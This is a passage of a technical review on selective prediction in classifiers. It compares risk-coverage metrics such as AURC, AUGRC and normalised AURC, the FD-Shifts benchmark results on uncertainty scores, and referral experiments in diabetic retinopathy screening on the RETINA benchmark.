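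Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed summarising the curve by the area under it, the AURC. For $N$ predictions, with $R_k$ the selective risk on the $k$ most confident,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k.$$

Lower scores are better, so the ranking with errors in the middle does about twice as well. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applies the same formula to language models.

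*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) computes the area differently, joining the points with straight lines and dividing by the width of the range from $1/N$ to 1. With that convention, the two rankings would score 0.270 and 0.155. The difference between the conventions shrinks as test sets grow, but on small ones it can exceed the difference between two methods' scores.

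### Accuracy and ranking in one number

A classifier can have a low AURC because it makes few errors or because it ranks its predictions well by confidence. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, note that an AURC of 0.05 can come from an ideal ranking or a random one. A random ranking has the same expected selective risk at every coverage, so a classifier that is wrong on 5% of inputs and ranks them at random has an expected AURC of 0.05. A classifier that is wrong on 30% of inputs also has an AURC of about 0.05 if it gives every error lower confidence than every correct prediction.

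Cattelan and Silva compared 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet. Some accurate classifiers had poor confidence scores, but a simple rescaling of the network's outputs fixed them. After rescaling, the classifiers ranked almost exactly the same by AURC as by accuracy. Comparing uncertainty methods by AURC across different networks might therefore mostly measure which network predicts best.

Geifman and colleagues tried to remove the influence of accuracy by subtracting the best AURC that the same predictions allow. The best ranking puts all errors last. For a large test set with error rate $\rho$, its AURC is approximately

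$$\text{AURC}^* \approx \rho + (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho).$$

With only ten predictions, an exact sum is better. The best possible ranking puts the two errors at ranks 9 and 10, which gives an AURC of $(1/9 + 2/10)/10$, or about 0.031. A ranking's excess AURC (E-AURC) is its AURC minus this minimum. It is 0.272 for the ranking with errors at ranks 1 and 10, and 0.118 for the one with errors at ranks 5 and 6.

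Subtraction does not fully remove the influence of accuracy. A random ranking has an excess AURC of about 0.049 if the classifier is wrong on 5% of inputs, and about 0.25 if it is wrong on 30%, although the ranking is equally useless in both cases. Cattelan and Silva therefore divide by the excess of a random ranking:

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*}{\rho - \text{AURC}^*}.$$

This normalised AURC is 0 for the best ranking and averages 1 for random rankings, the scale Paplhám and colleagues also use for their comparisons. It is 1.61 with the errors at ranks 1 and 10, which is worse than random, and 0.70 with the errors at ranks 5 and 6. In Cattelan and Silva's experiments, more accurate classifiers still tended to have a lower normalised AURC, possibly because they are also better at ranking their own errors.

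Even a perfect uncertainty estimate often cannot reach a score of 0, because that score belongs to a ranking made in hindsight, which sorts predictions by whether they turned out wrong. If every label were decided by a fair coin toss, even a perfect estimate could not predict which guesses would fail, and its normalised AURC would average 1. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the gap between a classifier and the hindsight ranking to randomness in the labels, a model too limited for the task, a poor ordering of inputs by confidence, small test samples, and other causes such as distribution shift. Only the poor ordering is a fault of the confidence score. They also find that recalibrating probabilities usually does little to close the gap, because the common methods rarely change the order of the inputs.

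The AUROC for detecting errors also isolates the ranking. Both example rankings score 0.5, because each puts 8 of the 16 pairs of one wrong and one right prediction in the correct order. But AUROC does not depend on how many errors there are. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method could raise its AUROC by damaging the classifier in a way that adds easily detected errors. They recommend AURC because it combines accuracy and ranking in one number.

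### How much one confident error should count

Three of the four people who made that recommendation later co-wrote *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024), which argues that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence.

In the example with ten predictions, an error at rank 1 raises selective risk at every coverage, and raises it most where the model accepts few inputs. This error adds $(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/10)/10$, or 0.293, to the AURC, while the error at rank 10 adds 0.01. The error at rank 1 therefore accounts for nearly all of the total AURC of 0.303.

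Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the weight for large datasets. If $G$ is the share of inputs on which the model is no more confident than on $x$, an error at $x$ has weight

$$-\ln(1-G).$$

The weights average 1. An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6. The weight grows without limit as $G$ approaches 1.

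Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalised risk, which is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all inputs, not just the accepted ones. Its average over all coverages is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. If there are ten inputs, with errors at ranks 1 and 10, the generalised risk is 0.1 at the first nine coverages and 0.2 at the last. With errors at ranks 5 and 6, it is 0 at the first four coverages, 0.1 at the fifth and 0.2 at the last five. The values add up to 1.1 in both cases, so both rankings have an AUGRC of 0.11.

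For large test sets, the AUGRC depends only on accuracy and on the AUROC for errors:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

The first term is the penalty for an imperfect ranking, and the second is what remains when the ranking is perfect. An accuracy of 0.8 and an AUROC of 0.5 give 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. The result in the example is 0.01 higher because it uses ten separate thresholds, while the formula treats coverage as continuous.

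The formula implies that higher accuracy or a higher AUROC always lowers the AUGRC if the other stays the same. AURC lacks this property. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that AURC ranked one method above another that had both higher accuracy and a higher AUROC. The cause was a handful of the more accurate method's 446 errors, which it made with high confidence on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. A few labelling mistakes in a test set can therefore change which method AURC ranks first.

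Traub and colleagues then ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets by both measures, and the top three differed between the measures on five of them. Some of these changes involve small differences. On SVHN, eight of the 13 scores have an AUGRC between 0.00338 and 0.00344. Still, the rankings were stable when they resampled the test data, so most of the disagreement comes from the measures and not from chance.

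Chow's analysis gives a further reason to prefer generalised risk. In his setting, a policy's average loss is the generalised risk plus $\delta$ times the share of inputs rejected, and selective risk does not appear. Much of AURC's value also comes from coverages that few users would choose. With errors at ranks 1 and 10, coverages of 30% or less contribute about 60% of AURC.

Confident errors do matter to anyone who wants to answer only the safest cases. The two example rankings have the same AUGRC, but at 40% coverage, a quarter of the accepted predictions are wrong in one and none are wrong in the other. AUGRC is the safer default for comparing methods when no particular use is specified, but like any average, it hides such differences.

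The Shifts benchmark uses retention curves, which plot much the same quantity as the generalised curve, along with a summary called F1-AUC. Regret-coverage curves replace the error with regret.

### When one operating point is better

A clinic whose specialists can review 30% of its scans will run its model at 70% coverage, so it needs to know the risk at that coverage. The risk is 14% with the errors at ranks 1 and 10 and 29% with the errors at ranks 5 and 6, so the first ranking is better for the clinic even though its AURC is worse. When risk-coverage curves cross, as these do, neither ranking is better at every coverage.

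The same holds if the user knows the cost of abstaining. Each ranking then has a coverage with the lowest average cost per input:

| Cost of abstaining | Lowest cost, errors at ranks 1 and 10 | Lowest cost, errors at ranks 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10, by abstaining on everything | 0.06, at 40% coverage |
| 0.3 | 0.13, at 90% coverage | 0.18, at 40% coverage |

The four error-free predictions at the top of the second ranking are valuable when the penalty for abstaining is small. When the penalty is large, the first ranking is better because its last prediction is an error, which the model can avoid by abstaining only once.

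Similar reversals occur with real methods. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes an experiment with Monte Carlo dropout in which one policy was ahead at coverages of 50–70%, which gave it a good area under the curve, but fell behind at 80%.

A user with a limit on risk needs to know the highest coverage that meets it. Cattelan and Silva report this coverage for three ImageNet classifiers with an error limit of 2%. One could answer 61.9% of inputs and another 36.2%. The third could not meet the limit at any coverage, because its error rate never fell below 5%. With its confidence score repaired, it met the limit at 55.3% coverage. For someone deciding whether to deploy that network, these figures are more useful than knowing that its normalised AURC fell from 0.44 to 0.17.

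Traub and colleagues acknowledge that selective risk is the right measure for a patient whose scan the model has already accepted, because that patient wants to know how often accepted predictions are wrong. They object to averaging it over all thresholds. When only some coverages are realistic, they suggest computing the area under the curve over that range.

All these figures treat errors as equally bad unless the loss includes their costs. If a harmless confusion is at rank 1 and a missed cancer is at rank 10, swapping them changes neither the AURC nor the AUGRC, but it determines whether the model catches the cancer by abstaining once. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with identical risk-coverage curves can differ in usefulness when errors have different costs, and that the less useful of two systems can even have the better AURC.

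### Thresholds after a shift

To report risk at 70% coverage, the evaluator sorts the test inputs by confidence and keeps the top 70%, so no threshold has to be fixed in advance. A deployed system has to decide whether to answer each input as it arrives, so it needs a threshold chosen on earlier data.

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, tested how well this works without a distribution shift, using a CIFAR-10 network with an error rate of about 7%. Gogulapati used 1,000 labelled images to choose a threshold on the entropy of the network's predictions that would keep selective risk below 5%. The threshold accepted 84.8% of new test images, with an observed error rate of 2.05% among those accepted. This rate was far below the limit because the procedure allows for sampling error in the 1,000 images. Gogulapati notes that the guarantee requires new images to come from the same population as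 the labelled ones. The guarantee of Geifman and El-Yaniv has the same requirement.

Distribution shift can make a threshold fail in two ways. The model may become less confident on the new inputs and abstain on so many that it is no longer useful. It may also make more errors at the same confidence, which raises the selective risk and may not be detectable from unlabelled inputs. For example, suppose a threshold accepts 100 photographs of cats and dogs, 5 of them misclassified. If the classifier is then given 20 photographs of airplanes and labels them all as cats with confidence above the threshold, the selective risk rises from 5% to 21%.

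Cattelan and Silva measured how much coverage a network loses if it has to maintain its accuracy under distribution shift. When their network answered every image, it was right on 80.8% of ordinary ImageNet images but only 58.9% of images with the second of five levels of corruption. To restore the original accuracy on the corrupted images, it had to abstain until coverage fell to 52.3% using the highest probability as the score, or 58.6% using the best repaired score. Thresholding the score could still select a reliable subset, but choosing the right threshold required labels for the corrupted images.

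The guarantee can sometimes be restored without new labels. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the outcome probabilities for each input do not. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) states that weighting the old examples by the ratio of the new input density to the old one restores the guarantee in this case. This is the same density ratio as in OOD detection, and it is just as hard to estimate here. Reweighting does not help with the airplanes, because the old data contain none.

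## What abstention tests have found and which uncertainty they test

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts to support their criticism of OOD tests. It compares confidence scores from several research fields by how well they indicate when a classifier should abstain.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues trained classifiers on six image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, wildlife-camera photographs (iWildCam), microscope images of lymph-node tissue (CAMELYON-17), and ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes (BREEDS). For each dataset, they trained a small convolutional network and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They tested the classifiers on ordinary test images and under three kinds of distribution shift.

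| Shift | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Image quality | 15 types of distortion at five strengths |
| Sub-class | The variety or origin of a familiar class | Unseen breeds of an animal, tissue from another hospital |
| New class | The right answer is not among the classifier's options | Classes held out of training, images from another dataset |

The simplest score was softmax confidence, the highest probability the classifier gives to any class. Softmax is the function that turns a network's raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities. The other scores included the largest logit, the entropy of the prediction, Mahalanobis distance, and three methods that train a network to estimate confidence in its predictions. Several more came from 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout. The FD-Shifts figures below are AURC multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better.

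No published method beat softmax confidence across the whole range of tests, though some beat it on single datasets. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict the probability of the true class, scored 132 on tissue from another hospital, compared with 143 for softmax confidence (lower is better). But on ordinary wildlife photographs, ConfidNet scored 143 and softmax confidence scored 62.

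Scores designed for OOD detection did best only on new-class shifts, mainly the far ones, where the whole context changes. When a vision transformer trained on house numbers was given CIFAR-10 images, Mahalanobis distance scored 48.8 and softmax confidence 52.7 (lower is better). When one trained on CIFAR-100 was given unseen varieties of its own classes, Mahalanobis distance scored 158 and softmax confidence 70. A user who expects both kinds of shift would therefore lose far more than they gained by using Mahalanobis distance.

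Some of these rankings arise because AURC also depends on the classifier's accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet separated errors from correct predictions better than softmax confidence averaged over dropout runs. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout method had a lower, and therefore better, AURC on both datasets (5.23 against 5.32 on CIFAR-10, and 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100).

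Jaeger and colleagues also found that a numerical error had been making softmax confidence perform worse than it should. Networks usually compute probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic, which has no numbers between about 0.99999994 and 1. Probabilities of 0.999999999 and 0.999999999999 both become exactly 1, so the score can no longer rank the two inputs. The effect is largest for very confident networks. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the rate of rounding errors was 82%, and switching to 64-bit arithmetic cut the AURC from 3.48 to 0.95. The convolutional network's AURC hardly changed. Rounding may therefore explain part of the improvement over softmax confidence that earlier papers reported for vision transformers.

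### Mutual information under shift

The dropout runs allow a direct comparison of the parts of uncertainty, because total entropy, average individual entropy (the aleatoric estimate) and mutual information all come from the same predictions. Jaeger and colleagues expected mutual information to do well on new classes, where the model's lack of knowledge should dominate, and average individual entropy to do well on ordinary images. These are some of the results for the convolutional networks:

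| Training data and test images | Total entropy | Average individual entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary images | 5.43 | 5.49 | 5.71 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 81.3 | 80.6 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 434 | 429 | 453 |
| CAMELYON-17, another hospital | 151 | 151 | 164 |
| iWildCam, new classes | 175 | 175 | 218 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 540 | 544 | 535 |
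| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 306 | 308 | 302 |

Average individual entropy generally did better on ordinary images, as expected, but it also did better on most of the shifts. The clearest exceptions are in the last two rows, where mutual information led by about 2%. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that the expected benefits of the two measures did not clearly distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

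These results are stronger evidence against mutual information from dropout than against epistemic estimates in general. All 50 dropout runs use the same trained weights, so they may agree on images where separately trained networks would disagree. FD-Shifts did not include deep ensembles, so its conclusion may be specific to dropout.

### Tabular data and other measures of disagreement

In the tabular benchmark by Bouvier and colleagues, a deep ensemble's epistemic uncertainty detected errors less well than its total uncertainty. The aleatoric part alone had an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.798 for the total. For CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, total uncertainty and its aleatoric part both had 0.806, and the epistemic part had 0.676. Adding the epistemic part to the aleatoric part therefore raised the AUROC by at most 0.002. The highest predicted probability did exactly as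 well as total uncertainty, as it must with two classes, because both scores depend only on how far the averaged prediction is from 0.5.

Wang and colleagues compared six epistemic scores with one another, so their study tests how best to measure disagreement but not whether disagreement is the right reason to abstain. For each input, they represented the predictions of several models in two ways, with three scores for each representation. The distribution-based representation gives each prediction equal weight. The set-based one, called a credal set, contains every distribution whose class probabilities lie between the lowest and highest that the models predicted.

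Neither representation was better overall, and the differences between scores were small. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged over all rejection rates ranged from 0.976 to 0.982. Wang and colleagues note that different scores often reject similar inputs and that the models were already accurate without rejecting anything. The ranking of the scores was still consistent. For each score, they counted statistically significant wins minus losses against the other five scores across six types of model, for a maximum of 30. On CIFAR-10, mutual information totalled −18, while Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predictions lie from a central one, totalled +28.

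The lowest-ranked score was the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the credal set. Its weakness is that it can stay the same when the models disagree more. With two classes, the difference is 0.92 bits whether the models' probabilities for one class range from 0.5 to 0.99 or from 0.01 to 0.99, although the second range is twice as wide.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Wasserstein distance does better because it captures the spread of the predictions more directly. Another possible explanation is that it follows the expected error more closely. Suppose two models give a positive outcome probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 at one input, and 0.02 and 0.18 at another. If the averages are right, the chance of error is 50% at the first input and 10% at the second. Mutual information is 0.03 bits at the first and 0.06 bits at the second, so abstaining by mutual information would reject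 the safer input first. Wasserstein distance is higher at the first input, so it could do better in an abstention test without being the better estimate of missing knowledge. The choice of epistemic score can matter more elsewhere. *Not Just How Much, But Where* reports that, in retinopathy grading, a score built from per-class contributions cut the area under the selective-risk curve by 34.7% relative to mutual information.

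### Larger pretrained models

FD-Shifts relied partly on small networks that are now dated, but later studies of pretrained models mostly agree with it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, applied the FD-Shifts protocol to 22 scores. Scores based on the predicted probabilities performed best at detecting errors on ordinary images, for both convolutional networks and fine-tuned vision transformers. Other families performed best on new classes. For the transformers, these included scores that measure how poorly an image's features fit the main patterns in the training data. The shifted tests covered only new classes, so they don't show whether softmax confidence still performs best on corruptions and sub-class shifts.

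Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested five ImageNet classifiers on distribution shifts that introduce no new classes. They tested each classifier on 75 sets of corrupted images, a set of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers, and a set of artistic renditions. For the three classifiers whose averages they tabulate in full, only scores that combined softmax confidence with another signal had a lower excess AURC than softmax confidence alone.

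Shin and Kim's own score, CANARY, combines softmax confidence with a measure of how unusual the image is for its predicted class. To compute this measure, CANARY removes the main directions of variation from the image's features, on the grounds that softmax confidence already reflects them, and measures the distance to training images of that class in the remaining directions. Shin and Kim set the weights using only ordinary images, and softmax confidence gets between 70% and 95% of the weight. CANARY reduced excess AURC (times 1,000) from 87.5 to 78.0 on the classifier with the weakest softmax confidence of the three, but only from 58.2 to 57.8 on the one with the strongest. The gains were largest on natural shifts.

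Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of mutual information in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*. They fine-tuned four copies of a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100. At 80% coverage, the ensemble was right on 94.2% of accepted images when they used softmax confidence to select them, and on 92.4% when they used mutual information. The AURC was 0.028 and 0.034 respectively. A second ensemble, whose members share most of their weights, gave nearly the same figures. These results come from a single run, but the difference is in the same direction as in the earlier studies.

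Turkoglu and colleagues did expect mutual information to be more useful for detecting unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the outside dataset, mutual information had a slightly higher AUROC than total entropy for the ordinary ensemble (0.825 against 0.819) and a slightly lower one for the more efficient ensemble (0.827 against 0.839).

Even total uncertainty from several models may not be worth the extra computation. In an ImageNet benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a single network remained highly competitive at abstention.

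### Why the ideal score needs only the total

Mutual information may do poorly at abstention simply because abstention does not call for it. Let $\hat y$ be the class that the model chooses at $x$, and $p(y \mid x)$ the true probability of class $y$. The expected error that Chow's rule compares with the cost of abstaining is

$$r(x) = 1 - p(\hat y \mid x) = \underbrace{1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)}_{\text{unavoidable error}} + \underbrace{\max_y p(y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x)}_{\text{regret}}.$$

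The unavoidable error is due to chance. The regret is due to choosing a class that is not the most probable one, and better knowledge could remove it. The rule uses only their sum, so a score that orders inputs by $r(x)$ is ideal for abstention even if it doesn't show how much of the error is regret.

If two models both predict 0.5 for input A but predict 0.99 and 0.01 for input B, the two inputs have the same total uncertainty, so a system that abstains based on total uncertainty treats them alike. Swapping their epistemic estimates, so that A gets 0.92 bits and B gets none, would not change any of its decisions. Even a perfect abstention result based on total uncertainty is therefore no evidence that the split into epistemic and aleatoric parts is right.

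Abstaining by mutual information alone can do real damage. The table adds an input C and assumes that the averaged predictions are correct.

| Input | Model predictions | Expected error | Total uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| B | 0.99 and 0.01 | 50% | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |
| C | 0.7 and 0.99 | 15.5% | 0.62 bits | 0.14 bits |

Suppose the three kinds of input are equally common and the system may answer only a third of them. If it answers the inputs with the lowest total uncertainty, it answers those like C, and its selective risk is 15.5%. If it uses the lowest mutual information instead, it answers those like A, and its selective risk is 50%.

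When labels contain no randomness, as in the setting that El-Yaniv and Wiener studied, the unavoidable error is zero everywhere and expected error equals regret. Clear photographs of single objects come close to this case. An accurate epistemic estimate should then rank errors about as well as any score, so the weak results of mutual information on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 may mean that it estimates epistemic uncertainty poorly. One plausible cause is that networks trained on the same few examples of a rare breed all make similarly uncertain predictions. Mutual information is then low, and the uncertainty caused by too little data is counted in the networks' average entropy, as if it came from randomness in the labels.

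### Errors that come from missing knowledge

Defenders of abstention tests can reply that epistemic uncertainty matters more under distribution shift. A covariate shift leaves the outcome probabilities at each input unchanged, so it cannot raise the unavoidable error there. If a model does much worse on images from a new hospital than on equally hard familiar images, the extra errors are regret. A method that misses this regret will rank the new images badly. At input B, a single network might output 0.99, which gives only 0.08 bits of total uncertainty, although it has an even chance of being wrong. Averaging it with a network that disagrees would move the input to the top of the rejection list.

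The reply shows that a good estimate of total uncertainty must include epistemic uncertainty, but not that the system must estimate it separately, because averaging predictions already includes their disagreement in the total.

There is some evidence that including epistemic uncertainty helps. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compares a single network with models that capture epistemic uncertainty on shifted tabular data. On two of the datasets, the selective-prediction curves separated more clearly at low coverage. On one of these, Phoneme, all the models predicted equally well, so better accuracy is unlikely to explain the separation. In FD-Shifts, however, including the disagreement between dropout runs made almost no difference on corrupted images or on tissue from another hospital, where total entropy and average individual entropy were within about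 1% of each other.

CANARY's gains indirectly support the reply, since they suggest that softmax confidence leaves out some information about how well the training data cover an image. However, CANARY measures this coverage by distance rather than by disagreement.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied another extra signal, which is whether a prediction stays the same under six mild changes to the image, such as a small rotation or blur. On ordinary images this signal detected errors less well than softmax confidence in every family of models, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation for the pretrained convolutional networks. It did add information when the confidence was misleading. It outperformed the gap between the top two logits on images with added noise, and it separated ordinary images from ones altered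 by an attacker with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence. The gain on noisy images did not carry over to new kinds of shift, so an extra signal that helps in one test may not help in another.

### Results that would favour each side

Part of Kalita and Singh's analysis could be adapted to test whether disagreement adds anything to the total. They proved that a mild change to an image can alter the predicted class only if the gap between the top two logits is at most $\sqrt2$ times the distance the change moves the logits. The original prediction already gives the gap, so only the movement can add information. They therefore tested whether movement predicted errors among ordinary images with similar gaps. The AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance.

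The equivalent for epistemic uncertainty would be to compare inputs that have the same averaged prediction but different amounts of disagreement between models. For example, two models might both give the positive class a probability of 0.7 on one group of inputs, and give it 0.99 and 0.41 on another, which also averages to 0.7. If the positive class is correct equally often in both groups, even under strong shifts, then disagreement adds no information to the averaged prediction and the objection stands. If it is correct 70% of the time where the models agree but only 55% where they disagree, then mutual information reveals errors that total uncertainty does not.

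Testing the claim that missing knowledge drives errors under shift requires another comparison, between total entropy and average individual entropy computed from the same deep ensemble at increasing strengths of shift. If the claim is correct, the advantage of total entropy should grow with the shift.

Disagreement might rise on shifted images merely because they look unusual, and since those images contain more errors, the advantage could still grow. Researchers could test this by adding labelled images from the new hospital to the training set. If the disagreement reflects missing knowledge, it should shrink most on the kinds of image where the new labels remove the most errors.

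## Referring patients in diabetic retinopathy screening

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is a leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. Treatment can prevent loss of sight if doctors find the damage in time, but reading retinal photographs by hand is slow. A model could diagnose the photographs for which its uncertainty is low and refer the rest to a specialist. This is selective prediction, and the referral rate is 1 minus coverage.

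### The first referral experiments

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, introduced the test that later studies follow. They used photographs from a competition on the website Kaggle, 35,126 for training and 53,576 for testing. Clinicians had graded the photographs from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced stage). One version of the task counted an eye as diseased if it had moderate retinopathy (grade 2) or worse, and another also counted mild retinopathy.

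They used Monte Carlo dropout, taking the average output as the prediction and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. They then set aside the most uncertain photographs, as if referring them to a specialist, and measured how well the network diagnosed the rest.

Their main measure was AUC, the same statistic as AUROC. Here it evaluates the diagnosis rather than the uncertainty score, measuring how reliably the network gives diseased eyes a higher probability of disease than healthy ones. For moderate retinopathy, AUC rose from 92.7% with no referral to 95.6% when the network referred 30% of the photographs. On Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 photographs, it rose from 95.5% to 97.8%.

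Referral worked less well when the uncertainty was the entropy of a single output from the network with dropout off. For mild retinopathy, referring up to about 30% of photographs this way was worse than referring at random. Leibig and colleagues concluded that the task needs Bayesian methods.

The network referred the most uncertain photographs, which came mainly from the grades on either side of the boundary between healthy and diseased. At one threshold, nearly 20% of the referred photographs belonged to patients whose two eyes had different labels, compared with about 8% of the retained ones. The spread across dropout runs, nominally an epistemic score, here partly identified borderline cases, which more training data might not resolve.

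### The case against small benchmarks

*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) turned the experiment into a public benchmark. Filos and colleagues, from the Oxford machine-learning group OATML, objected that their field usually tested its methods on the UCI datasets, small regression problems with 4 to 16 input features and often only a few hundred or thousand examples. They compared this to judging image classifiers on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits. Such tests do not show whether a method can handle large images, and researchers may end up improving methods that work only on small problems.

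They also argued that small tests rank methods wrongly. An earlier comparison on UCI data had placed mean-field variational inference (MFVI) well above Monte Carlo dropout. MFVI approximates the posterior of a Bayesian neural network by giving each weight an independent normal distribution. On the retinal photographs, both methods had an AUC of 82.1% without referral. At 50% referral, dropout had an AUC of 87.8% and MFVI 86.6%, a difference about as large as the standard errors. The difference in accuracy was clearer, with 91.3% for dropout and 88.1% for MFVI.

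Filos and colleagues also reproduce later UCI results in which dropout has the better log-likelihood on seven of nine datasets, which weakens this evidence for the reversal. The earlier ranking may therefore have reflected poor tuning more than the size of the problems, though the argument about scale does not depend on the ranking.

In their benchmark, the plain network and the dropout method used the same trained weights and differed only in whether dropout was on during prediction. Without referral, accuracy was almost the same, at 84.2% for the plain network and 84.5% with dropout. At 50% referral, it was 86.1% for the plain network and 91.3% with dropout. Better training cannot explain this difference, so averaging over dropout runs must have improved the order in which the network referred photographs.

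### How RETINA works

In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2021) extended the work of Filos and colleagues into the RETINA benchmark. They replaced the earlier network with ResNet-50, which has about ten times as many parameters, and compared more methods.

The training photographs are those from the Kaggle competition, known as EyePACS after the American screening organisation that supplied them. An eye is positive from grade 2 upwards, the level at which international guidelines recommend referral to an ophthalmologist. Only 19.6% of the training photographs are positive, so the training objective gives them extra weight. RETINA has two tasks, each with a different distribution shift:

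| Task | Training photographs | Shifted test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Severity shift | 33,545 from EyePACS, grades 0 to 2 | 3,524 from EyePACS, grades 3 and 4 |
| Country shift | 35,126 from EyePACS, all grades | 2,929 from APTOS, a collection from India |

The severity shift simulates using a model trained where advanced disease is rare. In the country shift, the patients and cameras differ, and the Indian photographs have more flaws, such as blur and dim lighting.

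The benchmark tests a plain network, Monte Carlo dropout, MFVI and three other approximations to a Bayesian network. The three others are radial MFVI, which samples the weights differently from MFVI; function-space variational inference (FSVI), which defines its approximation over the network's outputs; and the rank-1 method, which randomises only a small set of multipliers on the weights. Band and colleagues also built ensembles of three networks for every method, including a deep ensemble of plain networks.

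The referral test has four steps:

1. Average the model's predicted probabilities of disease for each photograph.
2. Compute the entropy of the average, which is the total uncertainty.
3. Refer a chosen share of photographs, starting with the highest entropy.
4. Measure accuracy and AUC on the rest, and repeat for every referral rate.

The results form a referral curve. With two classes, the procedure removes photographs with mid-range probabilities and keeps those with probabilities near 0 and 1.

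### Results on American and Indian photographs

The table shows results for the country shift at 0%, 50% and 70% referral, in per cent.

| Method | AUC, EyePACS | AUC, India | Accuracy, India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.4 → 91.1 → 94.9 | 92.2 → 80.1 → 55.4 | 86.2 → 87.6 → 85.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4 → 95.3 → 97.4 | 94.0 → 87.4 → 65.3 | 86.8 → 88.1 → 88.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 → 91.7 → 95.0 | 94.2 → 91.2 → 67.4 | 87.5 → 92.4 → 90.1 |
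| MFVI | 83.3 → 85.5 → 88.2 | 91.4 → 93.8 → 93.0 | 84.1 → 92.1 → 92.7 |

Referral improved AUC for all four methods on EyePACS. On the Indian photographs, it made AUC much worse for three of them, but not for MFVI. Band and colleagues concluded that, for most methods, using the uncertainty estimates to refer patients was no better on these photographs than referring them at random.

They stress that the usual evaluation would have missed this problem. Without referral, every method had a higher AUC on the Indian photographs than on EyePACS, and essentially all met the British National Health Service's minimum standard on the Indian photographs of detecting 85% of diseased eyes and clearing 80% of healthy ones. A clinic that checked only these figures might trust the models to decide which patients to refer.

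Referring half the photographs lowered the deep ensemble's AUC but raised its accuracy from 87.5% to 92.4%. Random referral would leave both unchanged on average, so judged by accuracy, the ensemble's uncertainty was far better than random at that referral rate.

### What AUC measures after referral

AUC can fall sharply even when referral works well, because referral changes the mix of diseased and healthy eyes. For example, a model might read 100 photographs, half of them from diseased eyes, and refer the 58 with the highest uncertainty.

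| Photographs | Predicted probability of disease | Before referral | After referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, correct | 0.99 | 40 | 40 |
| Diseased, wrong | 0.4 | 10 | 0 |
| Healthy, correct | 0.2 | 48 | 0 |
| Healthy, wrong | 0.99 | 2 | 2 |
| **Accuracy** | | 88% | 95% |
| **AUC** | | 98% | 50% |

Referral sends 10 of the 12 errors to the specialist, and accuracy rises. AUC falls to chance because only two healthy eyes remain, and the model gives them the same probability as the diseased ones.

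The general case is similar. After referral, the remaining predictions are close to 0 or 1. Let $a$ be the share of retained diseased eyes with predictions near 0, and $b$ the share of retained healthy eyes with predictions near 1. If the order within each cluster of predictions is no better than chance, then

$$\text{AUC} = (1-a)(1-b) + \tfrac12\big[(1-a)\,b + a\,(1-b)\big] = 1 - \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

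If a share $\pi$ of the retained eyes is diseased, accuracy is

$$1 - \pi a - (1-\pi)\,b.$$

AUC therefore weights the two classes equally even if one contains few eyes, while accuracy weights them by size. If referral removes nearly all the correct predictions in one class, a few confident errors left in that class can determine AUC.

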